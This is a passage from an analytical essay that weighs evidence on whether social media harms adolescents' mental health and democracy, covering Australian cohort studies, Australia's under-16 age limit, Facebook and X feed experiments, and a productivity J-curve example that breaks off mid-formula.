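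The organisers then wrote a summary of the evidence on each claim and revised it over three rounds in response to criticism. The experts gave the final summaries very high ratings for accuracy, but many of the summaries were cautious.

| Subject | What the panel concluded | Rated it accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescent mental health in the United States | It has declined over the past two decades | 99.2% |
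| Sleep | Heavy use can cause some sleep problems; whether it causes sleep deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
| Attention | The evidence is too weak to confirm that heavy use causes problems | 97.4% |
| Behavioural addiction | There is some correlational evidence but almost no experimental evidence | 92.2% |
| Isolation | The strength and even the direction of any effect probably depend on the person and the setting | 96.7% |
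| Girls' dissatisfaction with their bodies | It is associated with social media use, but the reason is unsettled | 96.5% |
| A legal minimum age of 16 | The evidence can neither support nor challenge the claim that it would help | 93.7% |

Nearly all the experts therefore accepted that adolescents' mental health had got worse, but they clearly accepted heavy use as a cause only of sleep problems. Every expert who gave a rating agreed that chronic sleep deprivation can harm mental health. But they had accepted only that heavy use causes "some sleep problems", which might mean falling asleep twenty minutes late. The panel did not establish that phones reduce teenagers' sleep enough to harm their mental health.

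The argument about isolation has a similar gap. The experts agreed that long-term isolation harms mental health, but they did not agree that social media isolates people. It may make some people more isolated and others less, just as effects differed between people in the HomeNet team's second sample.

Many experts believed more than they thought the evidence could prove. For example, more than half expected a minimum age of 16 to benefit adolescents, even though nearly all agreed that the evidence was insufficient. *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, another version of the paper, reports that the panel found insufficient evidence for most claims outside a short list.

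The panel may have leaned towards concern. Several prominent sceptics were not listed as authors, although the organisers had invited them all, and there was some evidence that critical experts were more likely to drop out. The panel also voted only on claims about possible harms, so it did not vote on Valkenburg and Peter's main finding, that online contact with friends can do teenagers good.

An eleven-member committee of the US National Academies had considered both harms and benefits in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024). It concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. This is mostly compatible with the Delphi result, despite appearing to contradict it, because the Delphi panel also found little causal evidence beyond sleep. In *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues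 reviewed the existing reviews and were more critical of the field. They complained of contradictory findings, too few long-term causal studies, and too little attention to what young people do online. In their view, these weaknesses had led people to misunderstand the harms of social media.

Both sides can therefore agree about most of the studies, but they disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak. Some people want to act on correlations because they think delay could harm another generation's health. Their opponents fear that a ban would cut off teenagers who depend on online support and distract from larger causes of distress, such as abuse at home.

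### Two Australian cohorts

Two Australian studies published in 2026 followed far more young people than HomeNet had, and they point in somewhat different directions.

Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. They compared those who spent more than two hours a day on social media with those who spent less than one hour, and looked at their mental health a year later. Among every 100 adolescents, about six more of the heavy users had high depressive symptoms. The data were compatible with anything from about three to ten. The gap was largest for girls aged 12 and 13, at about 11 per 100. (Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters* describes the overall figure as six of every 100 cases of depression, which is a different quantity and not what the team measured.)

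Because use came a year before the outcome, depression is less likely to have driven these teenagers online, though something else could have led to both. Susan Sawyer, one of the researchers, thought the results were a reason to consider an age limit below 16, according to EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents, landmark study reveals*.

The other study covered 100,991 students in South Australia and found the best well-being among moderate users. Compared with them, girls in grades 7 to 9 with the highest use had about three times the odds of low well-being, and boys had a little over twice the odds. But in grades 10 to 12, non-users also did worse than moderate users, and boys who used no social media had three times the odds of low well-being.

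These results can both be correct. The Melbourne team's comparison group was everyone who used social media for less than an hour a day, so any harm from complete abstinence would have been hard to see. The South Australian team separated non-users from light users but, as Reason (2026) pointed out, measured use only from 3 to 6 p.m. on weekdays. Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* puts moderate use at up to 12.5 hours a week, which would be most of the 15 hours available. The survey also left out late-night use, which presumably harms sleep the most.

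Most 17-year-old boys at these schools use social media, and those who don't may already be lonely, ill or short of friends to message, so the finding is not a good reason for a boy to open an account for his health. The study also collected fewer than two surveys per student on average, so it tracked change over time much less than the Melbourne study did.

### The first months of Australia's age limit

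In principle, Australia's law is a better test than any of these surveys, because it applies to whole groups of friends at once. It took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. But it doesn't stop them from viewing content without an account. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) explain in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* that a 14-year-old could still watch YouTube this way even if every platform complied perfectly.

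*Early days, early insights* (2026), by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, was the first official evaluation of the law. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% before the law took effect to 42.1% three months later. But 81.5% of the 803 children in the follow-up had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). About half of the children who kept accounts said this was because the platform had not yet asked their age, which was the most common reason given.

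Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, but they did report using messaging services and online games more often. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which could make it harder for parents to help if something went wrong. A more encouraging early change for the law's supporters was that the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74%. A researcher on another Australian study told The Educator that attitudes often change before behaviour (*Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health*).

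Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to isolate the law's effect on social media use by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would probably be due to the law. The researchers found no clear jump, but their main estimate for daily use was based on 49 teenagers under 16 and 38 over 16. The data were compatible with a gap of more than 80 percentage points in either direction, so the estimate is almost no help in judging whether the law worked.

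The simpler figures from the same study are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law may have reduced their daily use by as much as 18 percentage points. This comparison is crude, because use may grow at different rates at different ages, but it is a reason to doubt that a ban has no effect. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, had told the Science Media Centre in *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* that research pointed to a simple ban being "ineffective".

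A smaller study of 14- and 15-year-olds supports Woodward's side. In July 2026, 105 of the 136 teenagers surveyed had kept or created an account, and they reported about as much daily use as a different group had in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

Australia's law has not yet provided a test of whether social media harms teenagers, because most of the children who were supposed to lose their accounts kept them. The HomeNet experiment in Pittsburgh had the reverse problem, because the people who were supposed to stay offline went online. Suppose that losing an account reduced a child's risk of high depressive symptoms by the full difference between heavy and light users in Melbourne, or about six cases per 100. The share of children with accounts fell by about ten points, so the rate among all children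 would fall by only about 0.6 per 100, which a survey of 803 children could not detect. The first evaluation would therefore probably have found "no change in well-being" whether or not social media was harmful.

Better tests may come if the platforms enforce the limit. The regulator scheduled another survey for November and December 2026 and a final one a year later, and Barnes and colleagues planned a 12-month follow-up for December 2026. Other governments have begun planning similar limits before those results are in. Britain announced its plans in June 2026, when the Australian law was six months old.

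### Which change of mind had better evidence?

The turn from harm to benefit is weaker than it looks in the headlines, because researchers had never agreed that the internet was harmful. Kiesler and colleagues wrote in 2001 that research had not yet produced a consensus. The findings of harm had come from a handful of studies, and most findings of benefit came from studies with the same weakness, which was that they compared people who had chosen how much to use the internet. The best evidence that the effect itself changed is that the same team got different results from the same families a few years apart. For most outcomes, though, the early harm disappeared without turning into a benefit.

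The turn towards concern rests on better methods: a randomised experiment, a natural experiment, and surveys that measured use a year before they measured mental health. These studies support the claim that heavy use does some harm to some people, perhaps most to girls of 12 or 13. They don't show that social media caused the general decline in adolescents' mental health, or that a minimum age of 16 would undo it.

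The later concern and the earlier optimism are also about different questions. Valkenburg and Peter asked in their 2009 review whether talking with friends online made teenagers feel closer to them, while the 2025 Delphi panel asked what heavy use does to sleep, attention and body image. A teenager could benefit from messaging her friends after school and then lose sleep watching videos at midnight. Teenagers' apps also changed a great deal between the review and the panel. The shift to concern about heavy use is the better supported of the two changes of mind, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding about friends.

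## Did social media turn from a help to a threat for democracy?

Between about 2011 and 2017, the usual view of social media's political effects went from hopeful to fearful. Some of the early hopes were wrong, but much of the change came because attention shifted from dictatorships to rich democracies. The hopes began before Facebook existed, with forecasts about the internet.

### Forecasts of peace and understanding

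In *The Death of Distance* (1997), the journalist Frances Cairncross predicted that cheap communication would weaken propaganda and foster peace. One reason she gave was that governments would find the internet harder to censor than newspapers or television, so people in different countries could talk freely. The economist Layard reviewed the book in *The big picture* (1999) and drew more pessimistic conclusions from the same trends.

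Other forecasters went further, including the Republican politician Vern Ehlers, who said in 1995 that the internet would create a community of "tolerant world citizens". Elon University's collection of early predictions includes a May 1995 forecast that the new technologies would strengthen groups such as Amnesty International, along with advice to give international communication at least as much priority as foreign economic development. The collection also includes a sceptic, the writer Dinty Moore, who looked that year for evidence that the internet would transform global politics and "didn't find much".

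In *Why has the Internet changed so little?*, an openDemocracy article written around the time of the Arab uprisings of 2011, the media scholar James Curran compared such forecasts with what had happened. He thinks the forecasters saw that the internet was global, interactive and apparently hard to control, and wrongly inferred that society would become more global, more equal and freer.

Social and political conditions limited what the internet could do for democracy. Only 30% of the world's population used the internet in 2011, and only about 15% understood English, the nearest thing to a shared language online. Authoritarian governments licensed internet providers, blocked websites and frightened people into silence. Racists also used the internet to find one another across borders. Stormfront, a white supremacist site, had more than 52,000 active users in 2005.

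Curran describes a "broad consensus" in the 1990s that the internet would promote global understanding, but supports this with quotations from politicians and writers rather than a survey of specialists. The obstacles Curran lists are reasons to expect little effect, not evidence of a harmful one. Nobody measured whether the internet made people like foreigners more or less. The expected benefit for peace therefore seems to have given way to little or no effect, rather than to harm.

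### The years of "liberation technology"

The political hopes became more specific once people had mobile phones and social networks. Stanford University launched a Program on Liberation Technology in 2009. According to Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy, more than 35 activists, scholars and practitioners attended the first conference in October 2010 and discussed how to promote democratic change in authoritarian states.

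Diamond, who directed the centre, had collected examples of what they hoped for. In 2003 police in the Chinese city of Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old migrant who could not produce a residence permit, and he died after being beaten in custody. A newspaper exposed the killing in April, websites across China republished the story, and in June the government announced that it would close its more than 800 migrant detention centres. In the Philippines in 2001, text messages had helped gather more than a million protesters, and President Joseph Estrada lost power.

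Iran was the most dramatic case. After the disputed presidential election of June 2009, Iranians used Facebook, Twitter and text messages to spread accusations of fraud and call demonstrations, some of which apparently drew two to three million people. The government survived by beating, torturing and executing protesters, and tortured some dissidents to get their email passwords. Diamond still wrote that the internet was giving Iranians the knowledge and capacity to organise "that will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". The forecast has no date, so it is almost impossible to refute.

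Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, once believed that the internet would undermine dictators, but he attacked the idea in *The Net Delusion* (2011). Geoff Shullenberger's *The New Net Delusion* (The New Atlantis, 2020) summarises Morozov's two main arguments. The first was that Western observers had exaggerated how much the platforms helped protesters. Morozov cited an analysis that found as few as sixty active Twitter accounts in Tehran during the protests, while most of the tweets supporting the protesters came from outside Iran. Diamond had credited Twitter with bringing tens of thousands of people to a rally in Tehran, which seems unlikely with so few accounts, though word could have spread from them by text message. Morozov's second argument was that dictators would find the internet very useful for propaganda and surveillance.

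The Arab Spring, in the same year, seemed to prove Morozov wrong. Protesters organised on Facebook and Twitter, and the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell. But Curran pointed out that of the six countries with active uprisings, only Bahrain was among the top five Arab countries for Facebook and internet use. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had much more internet access than most of the six, and their rulers stayed in power.

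This comparison is good evidence that social media was not enough to start a revolution, but weaker evidence that it made no difference. The Gulf monarchies were also rich, which could explain both their good internet access and their lack of protests. A protest movement may also need only a few thousand people online to coordinate everyone else. *From Evidence to Model* (Meier, 2011), a draft review of the evidence, quotes another scholar, Drezner, who found it "exceedingly difficult" to work out how technology had affected the struggle between governments and activists.

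The strongest early evidence of a benefit came from a randomized experiment in the United States. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote in the 2010 congressional election directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. Another 280,000 voted because close friends had received the messages. That is about one extra voter for every 180 users, which could matter in a close race. However, the experiment measured the effect of a reminder to vote, which is a small part of what people see on Facebook.

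### A voice for whoever lacked one

By 2017 political scientists had to explain why social media, which had seemed to help democrats in Egypt, also seemed to help extremists in America. Tucker and colleagues proposed a framework in an essay also published in Portuguese as *Da libertação à desordem* (2018).

When newspapers and broadcasters were the only way to reach a large audience, a few people decided which opinions the public encountered. On social media, any user can post a message and other users can spread it. People whom the mainstream media had left out gain the most from this.

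Under a dictatorship, the excluded people include supporters of democracy, while in a democracy they include people who want to get rid of it, since editors would rarely have published them. An article from the Charles Koch Foundation, an American grant-maker, gives the example of the only person in a county who wants to overthrow the government. Social media made it much easier for that person to find like-minded people elsewhere. Tucker and colleagues add that the same change helped movements against inequality, such as Occupy Wall Street, so not all the newcomers in democracies were hostile to democracy.

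Governments then fought back. Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the essay, sorts their methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they post. At the end of 2016, 259 journalists were in prison around the world, many of them for work published online. But a government cannot arrest everyone who complains online, and widespread fear makes it harder for rulers to find out what people think.

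Friction is less visible. The government slows the internet, removes particular posts or manipulates search results, and many users never notice. Flooding exploits the openness that the optimists admired. Because anyone can post, a government can pay thousands of people to post praise or distractions, or use automated accounts to fill a protest's hashtag with rubbish until nobody can find the useful messages.

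Finally, extremists in democracies adopted these methods. They used trolls and automated accounts to harass opponents and make their own opinions look popular. Some may have used the same networks of automated accounts as authoritarian governments.

Tucker and colleagues offer this order of events as a hypothesis, and there is some reason to doubt it. Diamond reported in 2010 that China employed 50,000 internet police and paid about 250,000 people to post comments favourable to the government. Flooding was therefore well under way before the Arab Spring, and a careful optimist could have taken it into account.

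The framework explains how both the hopes and the fears could be reasonable, but it is less useful for forecasting. It doesn't predict which of the excluded groups will gain most, or whether their gains will outlast the government's response. Tucker and colleagues suspect that movements organised online may fade quickly because they lack the organisations that keep up pressure on politicians. The framework is consistent with both a successful revolution and a successful crackdown, so it would have been little use to someone in Cairo in 2011 who wanted to know which to expect.

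### What changed in 2016

Tucker and colleagues trace the change in mood about social media through Time magazine's Person of the Year. In 2010 it was Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and in 2011 it was "the protester". In 2016 it was Donald Trump, who thanked the magazine on Twitter.

In their *Introduction* to a collection of research reviews written around 2020, Persily and Tucker say that Trump's election and, to a lesser extent, the Brexit referendum changed the "received wisdom" about the internet and democracy. People surprised by the results blamed online disinformation, foreign interference and echo chambers, where people hear only opinions like their own. The two votes were poor evidence about social media, since people had many reasons to vote for Trump or Brexit.

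More recent research gives little support to the simplest version of this explanation. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of social media content and that Americans seldom share it. It cites a study that followed American adults in 2016 and found no clear relation between Facebook use and false political beliefs. Some fringe communities do circulate a lot of false and inflammatory content, so a small average could hide a real problem among a few people.

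Specialists also probably never agreed on the hopeful view. Persily and Tucker say the early research was scant and unsystematic, though it mostly suggested that social media helped democracy. Karpf remembers the optimism from the early Occupy movement and from IndyMedia, a network of activist news sites. His co-author Jackson replies that feminists, especially women of colour, had been writing about trolls and fake accounts on Twitter at least five years earlier. She also objects that Western journalists credited the internet with the Arab Spring and ignored decades of organising by activists, most of whom had begun long before they had Wi-Fi.

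Journalists, politicians and technology companies were probably more optimistic than scholars, and they had larger audiences. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, made internet freedom a foreign policy priority in 2010. The optimistic view was influential and had some academic support, but nobody has produced a survey or joint statement showing that most political scientists held it.

The later pessimism wasn't unanimous either. Persily and Tucker describe two camps after 2016. One emphasises fake news, hate speech and foreign interference. The other thinks these problems are exaggerated and that social causes matter more than the technology.

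Shullenberger argues in The New Atlantis that many pessimists kept the optimists' main assumption, that technology has almost complete power over politics. In 2010 people believed that democracy would spread if governments left the internet alone. In 2020 the software developer and political candidate Brianna Wu claimed that American politics would have escaped ruin if platforms and police had stopped an online harassment campaign in 2014. Both views leave little room for the influence of parties, wages or wars.

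The change of mood affected policy quickly. To protect democracy, Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened social media companies with large fines if they failed to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours. The law became a model for censorship in Russia, which adopted a near copy almost immediately, according to Tucker and colleagues.

### What 496 articles found

Public concern led to a great deal of research, most of it published after the mood had changed. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues finished searching for articles in September 2021, and most of the 496 they included were from the previous five years. They counted 354 associations between digital media use and the ten most-studied political outcomes.

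| Outcome | Usual finding as digital media use rises | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | It rises, from sharing posts to joining protests | No causal studies covered authoritarian states in Africa or the Middle East |
| Political knowledge | It rises in most studies | People who expect important news to reach them without effort may learn less |
| Trust in institutions | It falls | Trust in democracy rose in some Central and Eastern European samples |
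| Polarisation | It rises | Seeing opposing news on Facebook for two months reduced hostility between parties |
| Support for populists | It rises | Internet access reduced support for Malaysia's authoritarian populist government |
| Variety of news | It rises | People's online social networks still tend to be politically alike |

Social media's effect on democracy seems to differ by region. Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while most of the harms appeared in Europe and the United States.

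But researchers tended to measure different outcomes in different places. Causal studies of participation in established democracies mostly looked at voting, and those from other regions looked at protest. If researchers study protest in one country and polarisation in another, the map will show a benefit in the first and a harm in the second even if social media has the same effects in both. Some of the split is probably real, since several studies found that effects depended on local conditions. In Russia, for example, social media led to more xenophobic violence only in areas where nationalist feeling was already strong. Nobody knows how large the split would be if researchers measured the same outcomes everywhere.

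Trust in institutions, by contrast, usually fell in both democracies and Asia's authoritarian states. Whether this helps or harms democracy depends on whether the institutions deserved the trust.

There are also some signs that the beneficial findings are less reliable than the detrimental ones. For outcomes such as participation and trust, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 detrimental ones, while studies that shared their data reported 19 and 14. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations, and nine of those 13 were detrimental. These numbers are small, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no overall bias in either direction, but they are a reason not to judge social media's overall effect by counting the findings on each side.

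Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025), in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, repeated the review and extended it to March 2024, screening 2,567 newer papers and including 110. They found a few minor coding errors in the original, but none affected its main results. The newer studies showed the same patterns.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the replication, *The evidence is piling up*, claims in its headline that digital media "threatens democracy". Lisa Oswald, who co-led the original review, is more careful in the same release, saying that the *correlational* evidence is mounting and that researchers still need to find out "What causes what?" Repeating the review made it less likely that the original team had miscounted or picked an odd set of papers, but it could not make the papers better at separating cause from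 correlation.

### Experiments on Facebook

Researchers directly tested the echo-chamber explanation during the 2020 American presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* first measured what American adults saw on the site. Most of the content came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, although only a small fraction of it was political information or news.

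The researchers then cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from people on the other side and less uncivil language. But the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including hostility towards the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise, so the lack of a measurable effect can't be explained by too small a sample.

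This is strong evidence against the claim that a person's Facebook feed makes them much more partisan over a campaign. It is consistent with a review by Barberá that Persily and Tucker summarise. Barberá found that people meet opposing views on social media at least as often as they do offline, and that only a small share are in sealed-off communities.

The experiment can't rule out slower effects. An American who had used Facebook for ten years by 2020 might already have formed opinions that a few months of different posts would not undo. The experiment would also miss any effect on society as a whole, such as politicians becoming more outrageous because social media rewards them for it.

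Asking people to leave the platform altogether is a stronger test of its effects. Researchers asked people to deactivate Facebook during France's 2022 presidential election, and *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* compares their results with those of earlier experiments. Across the studies, people who deactivated their accounts gained about 0.05 standard deviations in well-being, equivalent to less than one point on an IQ scale. As in earlier experiments, the French participants who deactivated also knew less about the news than those who stayed. Facebook therefore seems to inform people about politics to some extent, as the optimists had hoped, even in a rich democracy.

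Evidence on polarisation is less consistent. In the 2018 experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, Americans who left Facebook became somewhat less polarised in their views on policy. That seems to conflict with the 2020 result, but they could both be right if political content makes people more partisan whichever side it comes from. People who leave Facebook lose all of its political content, whereas those in the 2020 experiment still saw plenty, from a different mix of sources. Field experiments on exposure to opposing views also had mixed results. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe one in which seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarisation, and another in which news from the other side on Facebook reduced hostility between parties.

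### How much of the change was a reversal?

Tolerance in rich democracies is the best candidate for a true reversal. Forecasters in the 1990s expected the internet to make citizens more tolerant, but most studies since have linked digital media with more polarisation and hate. However, the early forecast rested on almost no evidence, and the experiments suggest that the harm to an individual user over a few weeks or months is small or absent. The forecast of greater tolerance looks mistaken, but it is still unproven that social media is a major cause of intolerance.

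Evidence still supports the hope that people would take more part in politics. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that participation usually rises with digital media use, and the Facebook voting experiment supports the same conclusion. But people came to feel differently about some of the participants. A supporter of liberal democracy who welcomed the crowds in Cairo in 2011 might not welcome a far-right rally in Dresden, though both could show that social media helps people organise.

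A larger part of the apparent reversal came from this shift in attention. In 2011 observers were mainly asking whether social media could bring down dictators, and by 2017 whether it could damage elections in America and Britain. Its effects in authoritarian countries may well have worsened as governments improved their censorship and propaganda, but there is little good evidence about how much they changed. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no causal studies of participation in the region where the Arab Spring, the event that did most to raise hopes, took place.

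Mood best explains why opinion turned when it did. The change came within months of two surprising votes, before researchers had done most of the relevant work, so better evidence cannot have been the main reason. Some later evidence has supported the pessimists, particularly on trust, but there is much less evidence that Facebook decided the elections that made people pessimistic.

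## How can a technology's effect change after the forecast is made?

Public mood explains much of the turn against social media, but a technology's effect can also change after experts have judged it. More people may start using it, its maker may rebuild it, or firms and governments may slowly reorganise around it. People may also act on the forecast and prevent the predicted outcome.

### More people join

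A teenager who goes online before her friends will mostly meet strangers there. A simple model shows how her friends' arrival could turn a harm into a benefit. Suppose an hour online with friends is worth 3 points more to her than an hour offline, and an hour online with strangers is worth 1 point less. If a share *p* of her friends are online, and she spends that share of the hour with them and the rest with strangers, the hour yields

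3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

In the Israeli study that Valkenburg and Peter cite, 11% of adolescents were online. If the same share of the teenager's friends are online (p = 0.11), the hour harms her by 0.56 points. The effect is zero when a quarter of her friends are online and +2.6 points when 90% are. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect of either kind of hour. But they show how the effect can change sign as more of her friends come online, even though the software and the teenager stay the same.

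A researcher who studied this teenager at p = 0.11 would correctly report harm. To forecast what would happen next, the researcher would also need to know how the effect varies with p. They could estimate this roughly by comparing teenagers who have many friends online with teenagers who have few. They could then make a conditional forecast, such as "the internet will harm teenagers until about a quarter of their friends use it".

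The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive. Most of the early harms in the HomeNet families faded as more people went online, and online communication seemed to help only teenagers who mainly talked with existing friends. But online tools improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to adoption alone.

Valkenburg and Peter wrote that the condition for negative effects on social connectedness and well-being "no longer exists", but that would follow only if talking to strangers were the only danger. They also pointed out that the lack of inhibition that helps teenagers confide in one another may encourage harassment and cyberbullying. A school bully can reach more victims once the whole class is online, so this harm probably grows with adoption.

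The model also assumes that the value of an hour offline stays the same, but it may fall if everyone else is at home on their phones. Suppose an hour offline has lost 3 points of value by the time p reaches 0.9. The teenager still gains 2.6 points by going online, but she is 0.4 points worse off than before anyone had the internet. The internet would therefore look beneficial in a study comparing users with non-users, but harmful in one comparing the whole class with an earlier class.

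### The company rebuilds the product

Facebook and Twitter kept their names between 2006 and 2018 but changed a great deal. Facebook's News Feed, which Fair Observer dates to 2006, gathered friends' activity on one page, so users no longer had to visit each friend's profile to see it. Many other features that people now associate with social media came later.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Facebook launches the News Feed; Twitter opens to the public and shows posts in order of time |
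| 2007 | Facebook introduces advertisements targeted at users' profiles and activity; Apple releases the first iPhone |
| 2009 | Facebook adds the like button and begins to order its default feed by popularity; Twitter adds a retweet button |
| 2010 | Twitter starts selling promoted posts |
| 2012 | Facebook puts advertisements in the News Feed, including on phones, and adds a share button to its phone app; by the end of the year it has more daily users on phones than on computers |
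| 2016 | Twitter introduces a feed ranked by algorithm |
| 2018 | Facebook gives priority to posts that it expects to start conversations among friends and family |

These changes reinforced one another. Companies learned from likes and shares what people reacted to, and their ranking algorithms used this information to choose what to show next. Advertising gave the companies a reason to show whatever kept people looking, and smartphones let people look all day. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) examined 130,448 widely circulated links on Facebook from 2017 to 2022 and found that sharing reliably predicted how many people viewed them.

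A ranking algorithm that rewards reactions can promote posts that people dislike. In *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, Petrova (2026) reports on research into the feed of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers suspect that the feed conflicts with users' values because users reply to posts they disagree with, and the algorithm counts an angry reply as interest.

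Someone who forecast the effects of "the internet" in 2009 could not have seen most of this in use. The futurist Jamais Cascio argued that year that the internet was helping people find meaning in confusion and solve new problems. In Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), Cascio describes a "fundamental transformation" in what people use the internet for, from finding information to interacting with one another. But Cascio also admits missing the internet's effect on emotion, and that reflects a failure of foresight as well as a change in the product. Chat programs had been popular since the 1990s, so there were already signs that people wanted the internet for company.

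### What happens when researchers change the feed

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the political effects of removing algorithmic ranking from Facebook and Instagram feeds. During the 2020 American election, they gave a sample of users a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political knowledge, hostility towards the other party and other key attitudes did not measurably change.

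A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They knew less about the news afterward, but their opinions did not detectably change. Reducing posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

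These experiments suggest that sharing and ranking change what people see much more than what they believe, at least over three months. But *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* reports that Facebook made emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, which reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues used that feed as the comparison in their experiment, so their finding that people saw more untrustworthy content without ranking may not hold in normal times.

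A later experiment on X suggests a deeper problem. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the time-ordered feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

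Switching from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one moved users' views in a conservative direction. Compared with users who kept the time-ordered feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between parties or which party users identified with.

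The reason seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they kept following after it was turned off. Removing a feature therefore doesn't necessarily undo the effect of introducing it. This strengthens the suspicion that the 2020 Facebook experiments came too late to show how ranking had affected long-standing users.

The result shows that researchers need to study the introduction of a feature as well as its removal. Facebook's algorithm didn't necessarily have a similar hidden effect, because X in 2023 was a different platform under a different owner. The users whose views shifted also may not have been typical, since they had been using a feed that was not the default.

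Other researchers have tried to design better feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and moved down insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

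On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Their well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not measurably change.

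A redesign can therefore improve a technology's social effect, though this one didn't improve it by much. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because they could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing. They also think that politicians and journalists would post more constructively if the algorithm rewarded it. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that these incentives can also cause harm, because people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, and this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Feed experiments miss this effect because the people posting still face the same incentives.

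There is good evidence that redesign changed what users saw, and some evidence that it changed their politics. Nobody has measured how much of social media's present effect comes from features added after 2006. Some of the harm may predate the redesigns, as the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges suggests. Facebook has also kept changing since the 2020 experiments. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes one such change, so it is risky to apply the 2020 results to Facebook today.

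### Firms reorganise slowly

Even a finished product may take years to have its full effect, because people have to change how they work to benefit from it. A firm that buys computers may need to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and close some departments. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics mostly leave out this kind of investment, so they understate a new technology's benefits at first and overstate them later.

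Suppose an insurance firm with 100 clerks, who together process 100 claims an hour, installs computers. In the first year, ten clerks stop processing claims to redesign the forms and train their colleagues. The firm now processes 90 claims an hour with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten clerks have also produced a better way of working. If their work is worth as much as the claims they would have processed, then, ignoring the cost of the computers, the firm's true productivity has not fallen.

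Five years later all 100 clerks are processing claims again and handle 115 an hour, so measured productivity is 15% higher than at the start. Some of this gain is a return on the earlier redesign, which the firm paid for much as it would have paid for a machine. If the redesign accounts for five of the extra claims, the true productivity gain is only 10%. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

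Economists calculate productivity growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the part they can attribute to more labour and capital. Leaving out investment in reorganisation causes an error of roughly this size:

measured growth − true growth ≈ b·g_U − a·g_I

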